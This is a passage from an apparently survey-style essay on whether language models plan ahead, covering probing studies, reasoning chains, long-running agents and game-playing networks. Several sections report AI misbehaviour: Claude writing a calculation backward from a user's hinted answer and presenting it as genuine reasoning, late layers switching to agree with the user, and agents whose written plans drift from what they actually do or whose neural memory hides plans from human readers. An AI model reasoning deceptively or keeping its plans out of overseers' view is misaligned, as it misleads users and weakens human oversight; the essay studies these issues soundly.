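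The success of a small probe is more informative, since it means that the prompt's hidden states have a fairly simple relation to the animal. But this relation could come from the prompt itself, because a story that begins on a farm is likely to introduce different animals from one that begins at sea. The probe could be detecting the setting, even if the model did not select an animal until it reached that point in the sentence.

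Hanna and Ameisen's patching experiment gave some evidence for this explanation, because the other story's animal seldom appeared. Although the patch also forced the model to start its response with the first token of the other response, the animal changed at all in fewer than 30% of cases. The patch affected Llama-3 8B more than the Qwen-3 models, so the evidence against planning is weakest for the one model that both studies used.

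The experiment covers only one attribute of a response, the choice of animal. The topic of a paragraph, by contrast, affects almost every sentence, including the first, so replacing a representation of the topic might change much more of the text. That would still be weak evidence of planning if the model used the topic immediately, because the topic would then be part of what the model was currently writing about. Better evidence would be an early sentence that prepares for a point the model makes only several sentences later.

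Sampling many answers to the same prompt is a simple way to put an upper bound on how much a model could have decided before it started writing. The prompt's hidden states are the same every time, so the answers differ only because tokens are chosen at random. If the model introduces a fox in half of its answers and a rabbit in the other half, it cannot have settled on one animal by the end of the prompt, though it might have narrowed the choice to those two. If the same animal appears in every answer, the model may have planned it, but the prompt could also make that animal the obvious choice when the model reaches that point in the text.

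### Exact words in ordinary text

Ma and Rui's control experiment on ordinary text shows how quickly information about exact words runs out when the text doesn't have to rhyme. They had three models continue 1,200 passages from the Pile, a large collection of text for training language models. They trained a separate linear probe for every layer and each of several distances, using 1,000 passages for training and 200 for testing.

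A prediction counted as correct if the right token was among the probe's five best guesses. For predictions eight tokens ahead, accuracy fell to what guessing from word frequencies would achieve, in every layer of all three models. Each accuracy figure was measured on about 21,000 tokens and has a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so chance is unlikely to have hidden a large effect.

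The result suggests that language models do not usually represent the exact word eight tokens ahead in a form that a linear probe can decode. This is compatible with the findings on animals and topics, because a model could represent that the paragraph will be about foxes without representing that the eighth word will be "fox". The probes may also have missed some information, since most words appear rarely in 1,000 passages.

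### Measuring shared information with discrete codes

*Internal Planning in Language Models* avoids training a probe to predict a chosen target. The researchers argue that a probe's score depends partly on how hard the target is to predict. If the target is always 0, for instance, a probe will be perfect even though the hidden state contains no information about it. They instead measured how strongly two sets of hidden states are related, which takes three steps:

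1. **Compress the hidden states.** An auxiliary network called a VQ-VAE (vector-quantized variational autoencoder) turns a set of hidden states into one vector and replaces it with the nearest entry in a learned list. A second part of the VQ-VAE rebuilds the original states from that entry. Training rewards accurate rebuilding and also encourages the VQ-VAE to use many distinct entries. The entry's number is the code.
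2. **Count the codes.** The researchers run the language model on many prompts. For each, they record one code for the prompt's hidden states and another for the final-layer state that produces a later token. They then count how often each pair of codes occurs together.
3. **Calculate the mutual information.** For codes *A* and *B*, this is

*I*(*A*; *B*) = Σ<sub>a,b</sub> *p*(*a*, *b*) log [*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*)*p*(*b*))]

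Suppose each code has two equally likely values. The mutual information is 1 bit if *A* always determines *B*, and 0 if the two are independent. The researchers divide each result by the largest in the same experiment, so the values can only be compared within that experiment.

To test the method, they built artificial data for which they knew the true mutual information. The estimates ranked the cases correctly and came closer to the true values as the list of codes grew.

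For short path-finding problems, the prompt's hidden states contain about 590,000 numbers on average, and the VQ-VAE compresses them all into a single code, chosen from 256. The difference between the rebuilt states and the originals was about 75% as large as the originals. A plan that makes only a small difference to the hidden states could easily be lost.

### The horizon depends on the task

The researchers trained models the size of GPT-3 Small on two artificial tasks. In the first, the model continues sequences that follow an invented grammar. In the second, it receives the edges of a graph in random order and writes a path from node 1 to node 2. Short paths have four nodes and long ones have six, including nodes 1 and 2.

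For the grammar, the prompt's code shared the most information with the state that produced the first new token. By the eleventh token, it had fallen to about a fifth of that amount. The shared information also fell quickly in a larger model with more than 300 million parameters. Probes on the same task did clearly better than chance only for the first new token.

The short path-finding problems gave a different pattern. The prompt's code shared more information with the state that produced the second intermediate node than with the state that produced the first. The second node is next to the goal, so this pattern would be expected if the model worked backward from the goal, as the small tree-searching transformer of Brinkmann and colleagues did. On long paths, the shared information also remained fairly high for later nodes.

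The researchers also trained models with multi-token prediction, which uses extra output layers to predict several upcoming tokens during training. This method slightly slowed the decline on the grammar task. On long paths, it raised accuracy from 60% to 85% and spread the shared information a little more evenly over the nodes.

A model could reach the 60% without using the goal to choose its path. Each long problem contains two correct paths and one decoy of the same length that does not reach the goal, so a model that followed one of the three at random could be right up to two-thirds of the time. The 85% is better evidence that a model used the goal.

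### Correct paths that the model did not take

Because each graph has two correct paths, the researchers could test whether the model also represents the one it does not write. Using only problems the model had solved, they divided the information that the prompt's code shared with the unused correct path by the information it shared with the decoy. A ratio above 1 means the hidden states contain more information about the unused correct path than about the decoy.

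| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token only | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Multi-token | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1. The paths share only the start node and, for the two correct ones, the goal, so overlap between the written and unused paths cannot explain the result. The researchers conclude that the model keeps information about alternative paths and this information weakens as paths get longer.

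The second conclusion is less secure because the researchers measured shared information differently for short and long paths. For short paths, they compressed the whole path into one code. For long paths, they calculated the shared information for each node separately and took the average. Some of the drop from 7.60 to 1.45 may come from this difference.

A model could also produce a ratio above 1 simply by starting at the goal and marking the nodes connected to it. This would mark one node on each correct path and none on the decoy, so the hidden states would contain information about both correct paths before the model had fully worked out either. Even a full representation of both paths would not amount to search. As with "rabbit" and "habit" in Claude's couplet, the evidence shows that an alternative is available but not how the model chooses.

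### What the method found in natural text

For natural text, the researchers trained an eight-layer model on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and asked instead which earlier computations are most closely related to the coming tokens. They divided the hidden states of the preceding 192 tokens into blocks of 16 and measured what each block in each layer shared with the states that produced the new tokens.

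The most recent block and the last layers shared the most information. Within that block, most of the shared information came from the last position. Earlier blocks and lower layers shared less, but still a noticeable amount. A model could be using the earlier text to stay on topic, or the two stretches of text could be related only because they come from the same page.

The researchers did not test whether the model represents alternative continuations of natural text. Their measurements stop at the sixth new token, so they don't show how far ahead the model plans when writing a paragraph.

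## Written reasoning and long tasks: where the plan is kept

A model that writes out its reasoning can keep its plan in the text. If it finds the answer only by writing the steps, a person reading them can follow how it got there. But it may also settle on an answer before it starts, and then the steps may only justify that answer.

### A probe for answers, words and length

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, looked for early plans with a probe called Tele-Lens. The probe takes the hidden state *h* at one token and one layer, and computes a probability for every token in the vocabulary:

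softmax(GeLU((*h* + *e*<sub>δ</sub>)*A*)*BL*)

The learned matrices *A* and *B* compress the hidden state to 256 numbers and expand it again. GeLU is a simple non-linear function, and *L* is the model's own output matrix, which stays fixed. The learned vector *e*<sub>δ</sub> sets the probe to predict the token δ positions ahead. The researchers also trained versions of the probe that predict the final answer or the total length of the reasoning.

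They collected chains of thought on 12 tasks, training the probes on up to 4,000 problems per task and testing them on up to 500.

| Type of task | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Explicit steps | Parity (does a digit occur an even or odd number of times?), Cycle (does a path connect two nodes?), Subsum (what is the last digit of the largest subsequence sum?) |
| Steps implied by the problem | GSM8K, MATH and AIME (mathematics), MuSR and Zebra (logic) |
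| Knowledge and reading | CSQA, MMLU, GPQA, QuALITY |

The two models were Qwen3-32B and a version of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that the researchers had trained on these tasks with reinforcement learning. The trained model wrote about 1,000 characters of reasoning per problem, compared with more than 10,000 for Qwen3, and performed best on the three tasks with explicit steps. The researchers treat it as an upper bound on planning because it had been trained on the tasks and reasoned more directly. A larger model with the same training might still plan further ahead.

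### Parity: no answer until the last count

The models do little better than guess on Parity unless they write out their reasoning, in which case they go through the digits one at a time. The table shows the probability the probe assigned to the correct answer after each of the last three digits, and the highest probability it assigned after the model had counted all the digits. Guessing would give 0.5.

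| Model | Third-last digit | Second-last digit | Last digit | Highest value afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 7B model | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

The prompt contains the whole sequence, so a model could have computed the answer before it started counting. If it had stored the result in a form the probe could read, the probability would have risen earlier. In Cycle, the answer likewise became readable only after the model had written out a complete path or cycle.

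These results are evidence that the model didn't work out the answer in advance, but they are weaker evidence about whether it had a plan. Someone starting a long division knows which steps to take without knowing the result. Similarly, a model could plan to go through the digits in order and have no information about the answer until the end.

The probes for later words come closer to testing this. Xu, Yu and colleagues counted a probe as correct if the right token was among its top five predictions. In the trained 7B model, accuracy was above 50% for the next two tokens and generally fell as the distance increased towards eight tokens. It fell less on Parity and Cycle, where the reasoning follows a regular pattern, but regular text is easy to predict even if the model isn't planning. For Qwen3-32B, accuracy was much lower on all tasks.

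The probes for length also found little evidence of a complete plan. On most tasks, the first hidden states of the reasoning poorly predicted its length. Parity and Subsum were exceptions, but in those tasks the reasoning gets longer as the input does, and the model can detect input length without planning. In Cycle, the length of the reasoning depends on the path between two nodes, and prediction was unreliable.

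Length is an imperfect test of planning, because the software picks tokens partly at random and an early choice can make the rest of the reasoning longer or shorter. A model could also plan a general approach without fixing the number of words. The evidence supports the researchers' conclusion that these models lack a *precise* global plan, but it does not rule out a vaguer one.

### Why other studies find planned reasoning

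Other researchers report that models settle much of their reasoning in advance. Xu, Yu and colleagues cite Sheng and colleagues (2025), who found that reasoning is largely planned before generation begins, and Afzal and colleagues (2025), who found that the final answer can be predicted from the start of a chain of thought. Dong and colleagues' work on whole responses also suggests planning in advance.

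Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict. On CSQA and MMLU, which mostly test knowledge, Tele-Lens also found information about the answer within the first few tokens of the reasoning. A model can often answer such questions in one forward pass, so finding the answer early is unsurprising. Parity needs more steps than the models can carry out in one pass, so they have to work out the answer in writing. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis also showed this limit with star graphs.

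Even on the easier tasks, the early signal was weak. On almost every task, the best early probe chose the right answer less often than the model did when it answered without reasoning, and the gap was wider when the model reasoned first. Xu, Yu and colleagues describe the early signal as a "gist" that comes from matching patterns. The comparison shows that an early readout is a poor substitute for the finished reasoning, but it doesn't fully establish their description, because a probe may miss some of the information in a hidden state.

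The signal was still good enough to identify some questions that didn't need reasoning. The researchers let the model write five tokens of reasoning and measured the answer probe's uncertainty at each, on a scale from 0 to 1. If any value fell below 0.1, the model stopped reasoning and answered directly. Qwen3-32B skipped its reasoning on 16.2% of CSQA questions, 12.4% of MMLU questions and no Parity problems. Its overall accuracy fell by only 0.03 percentage points, but it skipped reasoning on an average of just 2.8% of problems across the tasks.

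The disagreement is partly about what counts as reasoning. *LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues that reasoning happens mainly in the hidden states, and cites evidence that these states carry information about whether a future answer will be correct. But a model could represent that a problem is easy, and that it will therefore probably succeed, before it has worked out the answer. Neither predicting success nor predicting the answer requires a plan for the steps in between.

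### The answer or the next word

A probe for the final answer can also succeed for a reason unrelated to any decision. When a chain of thought compares several options, it names them, and the hidden state just before each name has to contain the information the model needs to write it. If one of those names is the final answer, the probe can detect it in that state, and it can look as if the model has already decided.

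Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, distinguished the next option a model would name from its final answer by training a separate probe to predict each. They used a synthetic task, DecisionDepth, in which each option appears once in the prompt and in the same role, so no surface feature reveals the answer. They analysed only the problems the models solved.

The key positions were just before the model first named a wrong option, when it had not yet named the right one. In Qwen3.5-4B, the probe for the next option was correct 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%), and the probe for the final answer was correct 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%). Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result, with 86.7% for the next option and 24.0% for the final answer.

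The final answer became readable only when the model was about to state it. Sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, the probe was correct 18.2% of the time. This rose to 39.3% at four tokens before and 85.7% at one. A researcher who measured only one token before the answer could easily think the model had settled on a decision when it was preparing its next word.

Han and colleagues also used a different type of probe on Qwen3-8B as it reasoned about MMLU questions, and this time the final answer was much easier to recover than the next option. The early MMLU signals in the Tele-Lens study are therefore probably more than preparation for the next word. The researchers could not say what reversed the order, because the model, the task and the probe all changed between the two experiments, but the result fits the idea that models settle easy questions early and harder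 ones later.

This confusion can make an answer look settled when it isn't, but it can't explain the flat line in Parity, where the probe detected no answer before the last count.

Han and colleagues also tried to test whether these signals play a causal role, but their interventions failed the checks the team had set. They cite Cox and colleagues (2026), who decoded answers that models had committed to before writing their reasoning, and changed those answers by steering. Steering experiments like this are better evidence of early commitment than any probe.

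### Working backwards from a hint

Even when the answer is fixed in advance, the written reasoning can look like an ordinary calculation. In the hinted cosine problem mentioned earlier, Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for five times the cosine of a large number, rounded down. The prompt included the answer 4, which the user claimed to have worked out by hand. Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8, multiplied by 5, and confirmed the answer of 4.

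In the attribution graph, the value 0.8 depended on the 4 in the user's hint and on the later multiplication by 5. Claude had worked backward from the suggested answer to find a number that would lead to it, then presented that number as the cosine, the first step of its calculation.

This resembles backward planning, since a later number determined an earlier one. The main difference from the rhyming couplet is that the user supplied the goal, so Claude could read the 4 in the prompt and did not have to choose it or keep it in memory. We can't tell from one example how often models write such misleading steps.

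*Catching rationalization in the act* (2026) examines whether a model adopts a hinted option when it reads the prompt and then writes reasoning to justify it. The researchers trained probes on activations recorded immediately before the chain of thought. Such a probe could also succeed by detecting that the question is hard or the hint is persuasive, even if the model adopts the hint only later.

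### Agents that work for hours

An agent is a language model running in software that lets it take actions, such as searching files or running code. The software adds the result of each action to the text, and the model reads that result before choosing its next action. According to *Context Compaction Theory* (2026), most popular coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, share this basic loop. An agent can repeat the loop hundreds of times, and by then an early decision may be far back in the text.

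METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of the tasks AI agents can complete by how long those tasks take human experts. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. Most of the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity.

METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20. METR had warned that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its earlier set of tasks. The updated set includes much longer tasks, and METR estimated how long these would take a person. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks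 that take a person about a working week. The same report put the doubling time for task length at roughly 3.6 months.

Agents do worse on some kinds of real work than on METR's tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 35% of the company's research tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, up from 13% in March. Success rates varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, which is rarely true of everyday work.

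A time horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how far ahead an agent plans. An agent might finish a week's work without planning more than a few steps ahead, provided it keeps a good record of what it has done. METR gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals problems that make sense only to someone who knows what they have already tried. Such a task requires memory, but it would be hard to plan in full at the start because nobody yet knows what the problems are.

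### Plans kept in notes and earlier text

Much of that memory can be ordinary text. Suppose an agent has to move a program to a new database and starts by writing a to-do list: copy the data, change the queries, update the tests, remove the old code. After changing the queries, it can read the list, see that the tests come next, and work out how to update them. It doesn't need a hidden representation of the remaining steps. The list serves the same purpose as the activations that the Sokoban network carries from one move to the next.

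Earlier text works the same way even without a formal list, as long as the model can still attend to it. But a model can process only a limited amount of text at once, roughly 200,000 to a million tokens in current agents according to *REMORY* (2026). As an agent approaches the limit, the software compacts the text by replacing earlier work with a summary, and the agent continues from that summary.

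Compaction limits how long a latent plan can last, because it removes the earlier positions along with any unwritten information in their hidden states. A plan can therefore last through many compactions only if the agent writes it down, in the summary or elsewhere, or can work it out again.

Some systems have the agent choose what to keep. *SWE-MeM* (2026) gives the agent a tool for compressing a chosen stretch of earlier work. To use the tool, the agent must assess its progress and unfinished subtasks, write the text that will replace that stretch, and state the remaining work. The statement of remaining work is in effect a to-do list that the agent rewrites at each compression.

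Agents can also save text outside the model's context. The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) describes how software selects what to keep in the context, what to summarize and what to put in lasting storage. The survey warns that an agent without good memory management can repeat searches or make changes that conflict with its earlier changes.

Writing a plan down does not ensure that an agent will follow it. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) notes that current coding agents keep their lasting memory in documents, such as an instruction file or a written plan, that they have to look up deliberately. It cites a benchmark on which models were much worse at acting on a standing instruction at the right moment than at retrieving a stated fact. In the database example, an agent might correctly report that it must back up the data before deleting anything, and still delete a file without a backup.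 On the benchmark, performance on standing instructions got worse as the context grew longer.

Written plans are useful for oversight because people can read and edit them, but this advantage may shrink. *REMORY* adds a neural network that carries information across compaction alongside the written summary, and reports consistent gains for two models on long tasks. The gains suggest that written summaries leave out information agents can use. But a neural memory can't be read like a to-do list, so more of a plan could also carry over without people seeing it.

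### What researchers have read inside agents

Interpretability researchers have also begun to apply probes to agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether probes could predict GPT-OSS-20B's next several actions from its activations. Using activations recorded before the model reasoned about its next move, the best probe predicted all of the next five actions correctly 7.3% of the time and all of the next seven 3.8% of the time. Random guessing among the four possible actions would succeed about 0.1% and 0.006% of the time, respectively.

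After the model had reasoned, the probe predicted the next action more accurately (66.5%) but long sequences less accurately. The researchers suggest that reasoning makes the activations more useful for the immediate choice but leaves less information in them about the longer route.

The results are consistent with a coarse plan, but guessing is a weak comparison. A probe that predicted each action separately with about 59% accuracy would also get five actions right 7.3% of the time. If the agent often repeats an action, such as moving several squares in the same direction, a probe could match this result using only the next action. A better comparison would be a predictor given only the current situation and the agent's habits.

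Other studies of agents examine failures and tool use. *From Actions to Understanding* (2026) trains linear probes to distinguish successful from failing steps and so find where a long task starts to go wrong. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) looks for a signal, present before the reasoning begins, of the decision to use a tool, and tests how changing that signal alters the reasoning. Detecting a failure or a choice of tool is relevant to planning, but it is much less than tracing a plan that an agent follows for hours.

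It is unclear even how an agent forms a written plan. When it lists four steps for moving a database, it may already represent the last step while writing the first, or each step may follow from the ones before it. The finished list does not show which, just as a finished poem does not show whether its rhymes were planned. Having the list in the context also does not show that the agent uses it, because the model could work out each step anew from the original request and the state of the files.

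If a test fails, an agent may change its approach without updating its written plan, so a person monitoring it reads a plan the agent no longer follows. When an agent stops following a plan, it may have rejected the plan for a good reason, or the plan may have lost its influence as the text grew longer. An observer who sees only the actions often cannot tell which.

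## What the cases share, where they differ, and why no general account follows

The evidence for planning is most complete where the network is small or the plan is short. Researchers can follow a Sokoban network's plan from the first marks on the board to the move the network makes, but nobody has shown that an agent working for hours has a plan it hasn't written down. The table compares the main cases. The language models in its last eight rows learned mainly by predicting text.

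| Case | Network and training | Horizon | Evidence | Alternatives represented? | Algorithm described? | Earlier output changes to serve the plan? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Leela's policy network, imitating the results of a search | 3 to 5 moves, weakly 7 | Patching, blocked attention, probes | Two lines, in selected puzzles | Partly | Yes, the first move |
| Sokoban | DRC, learning from rewards | About 50 steps | Edits to the plan, analysis of weights | Yes, with a known way of selecting one | Mostly | Yes |
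| Paths through trees | Six-layer transformer, predicting correct paths | 5 edges, more by joining pieces | Causal scrubbing, patching | No, only one path leads back from the goal | Mostly | Yes, the first node |
| Paths through graphs | Models the size of GPT-3 Small, predicting correct paths | To the end of a six-node path | Shared information | Yes, an unused correct path | No | Not tested |
| "a" or "an" | Qwen-3 14B | 2 tokens | Feature circuits, edits to features | Not tested | In outline | Yes, mainly for "an" |
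| Python code | Gemma-2-2B | 8 tokens in the clearest example | Subtraction of features | Not tested | No | Yes, in 13 of 60 tasks |
| Couplets | Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7 words | Feature circuits, edits to features | Yes, "rabbit" and "habit" | In outline | Yes |
| Couplets | Gemma-3-27B | About 8 tokens, for the rhyme's sound | Patching, steering | Unclear | Only the route the rhyme takes | Disputed |
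| Couplets | Qwen-3 14B | A few words | Feature circuits, steering | Not tested | In outline | Little |
| Animal in a story | Llama-3 8B | One sentence | Probes (patching mostly failed) | Not tested | No | Not shown |
| Written reasoning | Qwen3-32B and a 7B model with reinforcement learning | A few tokens | Probes | Not tested | No | Not tested |
| Agent's actions | GPT-OSS-20B | 5 to 7 actions, weakly | Probes | Not tested | No | Not tested |

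In most cases with causal evidence, the network represents something that will come later and uses it to choose something earlier. Hanna and Ameisen describe a recurring pattern in their successful circuits, in which features for the planned word activate other features that change the words leading up to it. Claude's couplet follows the same pattern. In Leela, an attention head similarly carries information from the square of a later move to the square of the first. But any network that prepares for a later event has to pass information about it to an earlier choice, so the resemblance does little to explain how the network settled on that event or chose between candidates.

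The planning horizons in these cases cannot be ranked, because their units differ. Fifty steps in Sokoban may include long stretches of walking, while the tree-searching transformer performs a separate operation for each edge of the tree. The seven words in Claude's line might depend on a single decision.

It is also hard to explain why two cases gave different results, because the cases usually differ in several ways at once. Claude 3.5 Haiku seems to prepare for its rhymes more than Qwen-3 14B does, but the two models were trained differently, probably differ in size, and were studied with different tools. To find the cause, researchers would have to give several models the same task, as they have with couplets, and also give one model many tasks. Qwen-3 14B is the closest to having been tested on many tasks. It succeeded with "an" and "is" but not with Spanish articles or couplets, which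 is evidence against a single planning skill that it applies everywhere. However, couplets are also a harder task, and the model may be weak in Spanish.

### Combinations that nobody has tested

Two researchers who say that a model plans may mean quite different things. Planning can vary in at least seven ways:

- **Horizon:** how far ahead the plan reaches.
- **Specificity:** whether the plan fixes an exact word, a sound or only a topic.
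- **Options:** whether the network represents one outcome or several.
- **Dependency:** how many steps the network has to settle in order before it can reach the goal.
- **Implicit or explicit:** whether the network merely stores information that may help later, or changes its present choice because of a future constraint. ("Explicit" in this sense does not mean that the plan is written down.)
- **Internal or written:** whether the plan is in the activations or in the text.
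- **Consistency:** whether the network keeps to its plan or reconsiders it at each step.

The best evidence from language models covers only a small part of this range. In a couplet or a choice of article, the plan is internal, concerns one specific word or sound, and has to satisfy one or two constraints a few tokens away.

No study in the table tests a plan with several different dependent steps in ordinary prose. Suppose a mystery story ends with a detective unmasking a left-handed thief. The detective must first notice a smudged signature, so someone must have signed a letter earlier. A model that planned this story internally would need to work back from the thief to the smudge, and from the smudge to the letter. Star graphs also require many steps, but every step is the same operation.

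The Sokoban network drops a route that runs into a wall, but researchers have not tested whether a language model also drops a planned rhyme when the line no longer suits it. They could let Claude plan to end a line with "rabbit", force an unsuitable phrase into the middle, and check whether "habit" replaces "rabbit" as the planned word at that point or only at the end of the line.

Researchers have not yet causally tested long, vague plans. They have decoded the topic of a coming paragraph, but nobody has changed that topic inside a model and shown that an earlier sentence changes to fit it. Nobody has yet studied an agent's written plan and internal plan together, either. An agent might revise its internal plan first and its to-do list later, or not at all, and a study that examined only one of them could not detect the mismatch.

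### What carries over from games

The chess and Sokoban studies explain more than any study of a language model, but they relied on labelled squares and, in chess, mostly on single correct lines of play. Ordinary text offers neither, so we can't assume from these studies that language models do something similar.

The networks are also specialized. Leela uses all its parameters for one game, in which looking ahead often improves its predictions. A language model must learn a wide range of skills, and only some of its tokens depend on planning. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that backward planning is hard to learn because the model must also learn how each kind of planned word constrains the words before it. A model may therefore learn to plan only after it has exhausted simpler ways to reduce its error.

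Training differs too. In training, a bad push hurt the Sokoban network later in the level, whereas a language model trained with teacher forcing never has to continue from its own mistakes. Leela's policy network learns by imitation, as a language model does, but it imitates the outcome of a search that explored many alternatives, while most text leaves out the alternatives its writer rejected.

Recurrence is a further difference in Sokoban, since attention to earlier states and written notes replace it only partly in a language model.

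Leela is a transformer without recurrence, yet it looks ahead in a single forward pass, so in general neither the architecture nor training by imitation rules out look-ahead.

Games also let researchers check their methods against known answers. In Sokoban, edits to the path channels suggested that the earlier probe had picked up some activity that accompanies the plan without driving it. Researchers who steer a language model along a probe's direction could make the same mistake, and it would be much harder to notice. Jenner and colleagues used a weak network to discard easy puzzles, and a small language model could similarly filter out sentences that need no planning.

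In 63.4% of the forgotten puzzles that Sandmann and colleagues studied, Leela still favored the right move after its last attention step, and the final MLP then overrode it. They cite similar findings in language models, where late layers replaced a correct answer from the middle layers because the prompt contained false examples or because the model tended to agree with the user. A language model may therefore not write a word it has planned.

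Sandmann and colleagues also compare Leela's training with that of reasoning models. A reasoning model guides a search through possible chains of thought, and reinforcement learning trains it on the successful ones, much as Leela learns from its search program. The comparison is imperfect because Leela must fit the search's result into one pass, while a reasoning model can keep writing out its search.

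### Separate mechanisms or a shared medium

Hanna and Ameisen think that language models acquire planning abilities piecemeal. On this view, whether a model plans depends on its size, the task's complexity, how often the task occurs in training, and how much it affects the training error. A model too small to learn two kinds of planning will learn the one that reduces its error more. Article-noun agreement comes up constantly in English text, whereas few texts require a couplet.

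Qwen-3 14B appears to use different circuits for choosing an article and for rhyming. It chooses the article to fit the noun that will follow, but it looks back for a rhyme only near the end of a line. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* reports similar variation in Gemma-2-2B within a single kind of task, Python programming.

Different circuits can still share parts, such as the noun features, which are not specific to planning. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues describe this kind of reuse more generally. They argue that models keep a small set of word-like concepts in a common format that many processes can read and write. For example, when they replaced "France" with "China" in this format, a model changed its answers about the capital, the language and the continent.

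In this picture, a planned rhyme is one more concept in the shared medium. Swapping "fight" for "light" in Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed both the couplet's rhyme and the word before it. This explains how a plan could be available to many processes, but not how the model makes the plan. The evidence that the picture applies to planning also comes mainly from that one couplet. Gurnee and colleagues found that routine processing, such as continuing a Spanish passage in Spanish, does not depend on the medium. If choosing "an" is also routine, the simplest planning in language models may take place outside the medium.

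### Collections of heuristics

A third possibility is that models plan by combining many narrow rules of thumb rather than following a general procedure. The best evidence for such a mechanism comes from arithmetic. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined how Llama3-8B, Llama3-70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J answer prompts such as "226 − 68 =". Each number was small enough to be a single token.

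The researchers used activation patching to find which parts of the network mattered for arithmetic. In Llama3-8B, a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, where the MLPs in the upper half of the network produce the answer. Together with the first MLP, these parts accounted for 96% of the model's performance, measured by the score it gave the correct answer. In the upper MLPs, about 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough.

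Most of these neurons respond to a simple pattern. One activates when the result of a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and raises the score of every number in that range. Others respond to patterns such as the first number being even. Each neuron changes the scores only slightly, but many different patterns apply to 226 − 68, and their combined effect gives 158 the highest score. The researchers could assign 91% of the most important neurons to at least one such rule.

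To test whether the rules cause the answers, Nikankin and colleagues set all the neurons for one rule to zero. Accuracy on problems that the rule covers fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and fell less on other problems. Removing neurons from several relevant rules at once lowered accuracy much further. In Pythia-6.9B, removing 25 neurons per layer brought it close to zero. The collection of rules formed gradually during that model's training, and the researchers found no sign that it had replaced an earlier method.

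The mechanism differed across the four operations, since about 45% of the important neurons for each operator mattered only for that operator. When the model made a mistake, it still had enough relevant rules, but together they supported the right answer slightly less than when it answered correctly.

The researchers behind these results defined the types of rule themselves, so they may have imposed human categories on the network. The models also read a number such as 226 as one token, which makes it harder for them to add digit by digit as people do. Models that read each digit separately might use a different method.

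Applying the result to planning requires a further inference, because the model writes the answer to 226 − 68 immediately. The closest parallel among the planning studies is Gemma-2-2B's reply to the carrot couplet, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." The circuit for "habit" contained features for sounds and features for compulsion, as in "had to grab", and the features that promoted the word affected the output only at the last step. The model seems to have produced a good rhyme from two loose associations, without planning it.

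Simple rules can also combine to produce planning. Each kernel in the Sokoban network does little more than extend a path by one square, yet together the kernels find routes through levels the network has never played, because each extension becomes the starting point for the next. In contrast, the arithmetic neurons mostly act in parallel, each adding support for some answers. Finding many simple parts in a language model would therefore not show that it lacks a planning algorithm. A researcher would have to find out whether the parts work in sequence and whether the same sequence solves new problems.

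### Where the predictions conflict

A model can be asked to write a sentence that ends in a colour and begins with that colour's first letter, such as "Birds crossed a sky of brilliant blue." This constraint is probably rare in training. To meet it reliably, the model must choose the colour before it writes the first word.

If models plan through a shared medium, "blue" should appear there before the sentence begins, and replacing it with "green" should change the first word to one that starts with G. The model would need little practice with the task, because a process that finds first letters could read a colour from the medium as easily as anything else. The same kind of replacement should work for many other unfamiliar constraints.

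The piecemeal view gives much less reason to expect this. A model that is good at choosing "an" might fail completely with colours, because nothing in its training would have taught it to connect a final colour to an opening letter. If it succeeded, that would be little evidence of how it would do on the next unfamiliar task.

If the model relies on a collection of heuristics, it should do better with some colours than others. It might do well with "blue", which is common and suits many openings, and badly with "maroon". Removing one group of neurons should affect only some colours, and no single replacement should reliably control both the beginning and the end of the sentence.

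The clearest disagreement is therefore over whether one kind of intervention would work across many unfamiliar tasks. If it did, the result would be hard to explain with separate mechanisms or narrow rules. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the Jacobian lens covers only concepts that fit in one token and might miss the plan. Researchers would also have to confirm that the model could do the task, because if it never planned the colour, there would be no plan to replace.

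The three pictures may also describe different parts of the same process. When Claude Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the intermediate results 21 and 42 appeared in the shared medium before 49. Heuristics could have produced each number, and the medium could have carried it to the next step. Nobody has examined both the heuristics and the medium in the same model. Gurnee and colleagues also found that their replacements worked poorly for number words, perhaps because models calculate with small numbers outside the medium. The combined picture is plausible, but almost any result would fit it unless it specifies when a model uses the medium and when it relies on a dedicated circuit.

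### Whether reinforcement learning strengthens planning

The piecemeal view suggests one way to make models plan more, which Hanna and Ameisen proposed but did not test. On-policy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from text it has written itself, may create more pressure to plan than teacher forcing does, because the model has to continue from its own mistakes.

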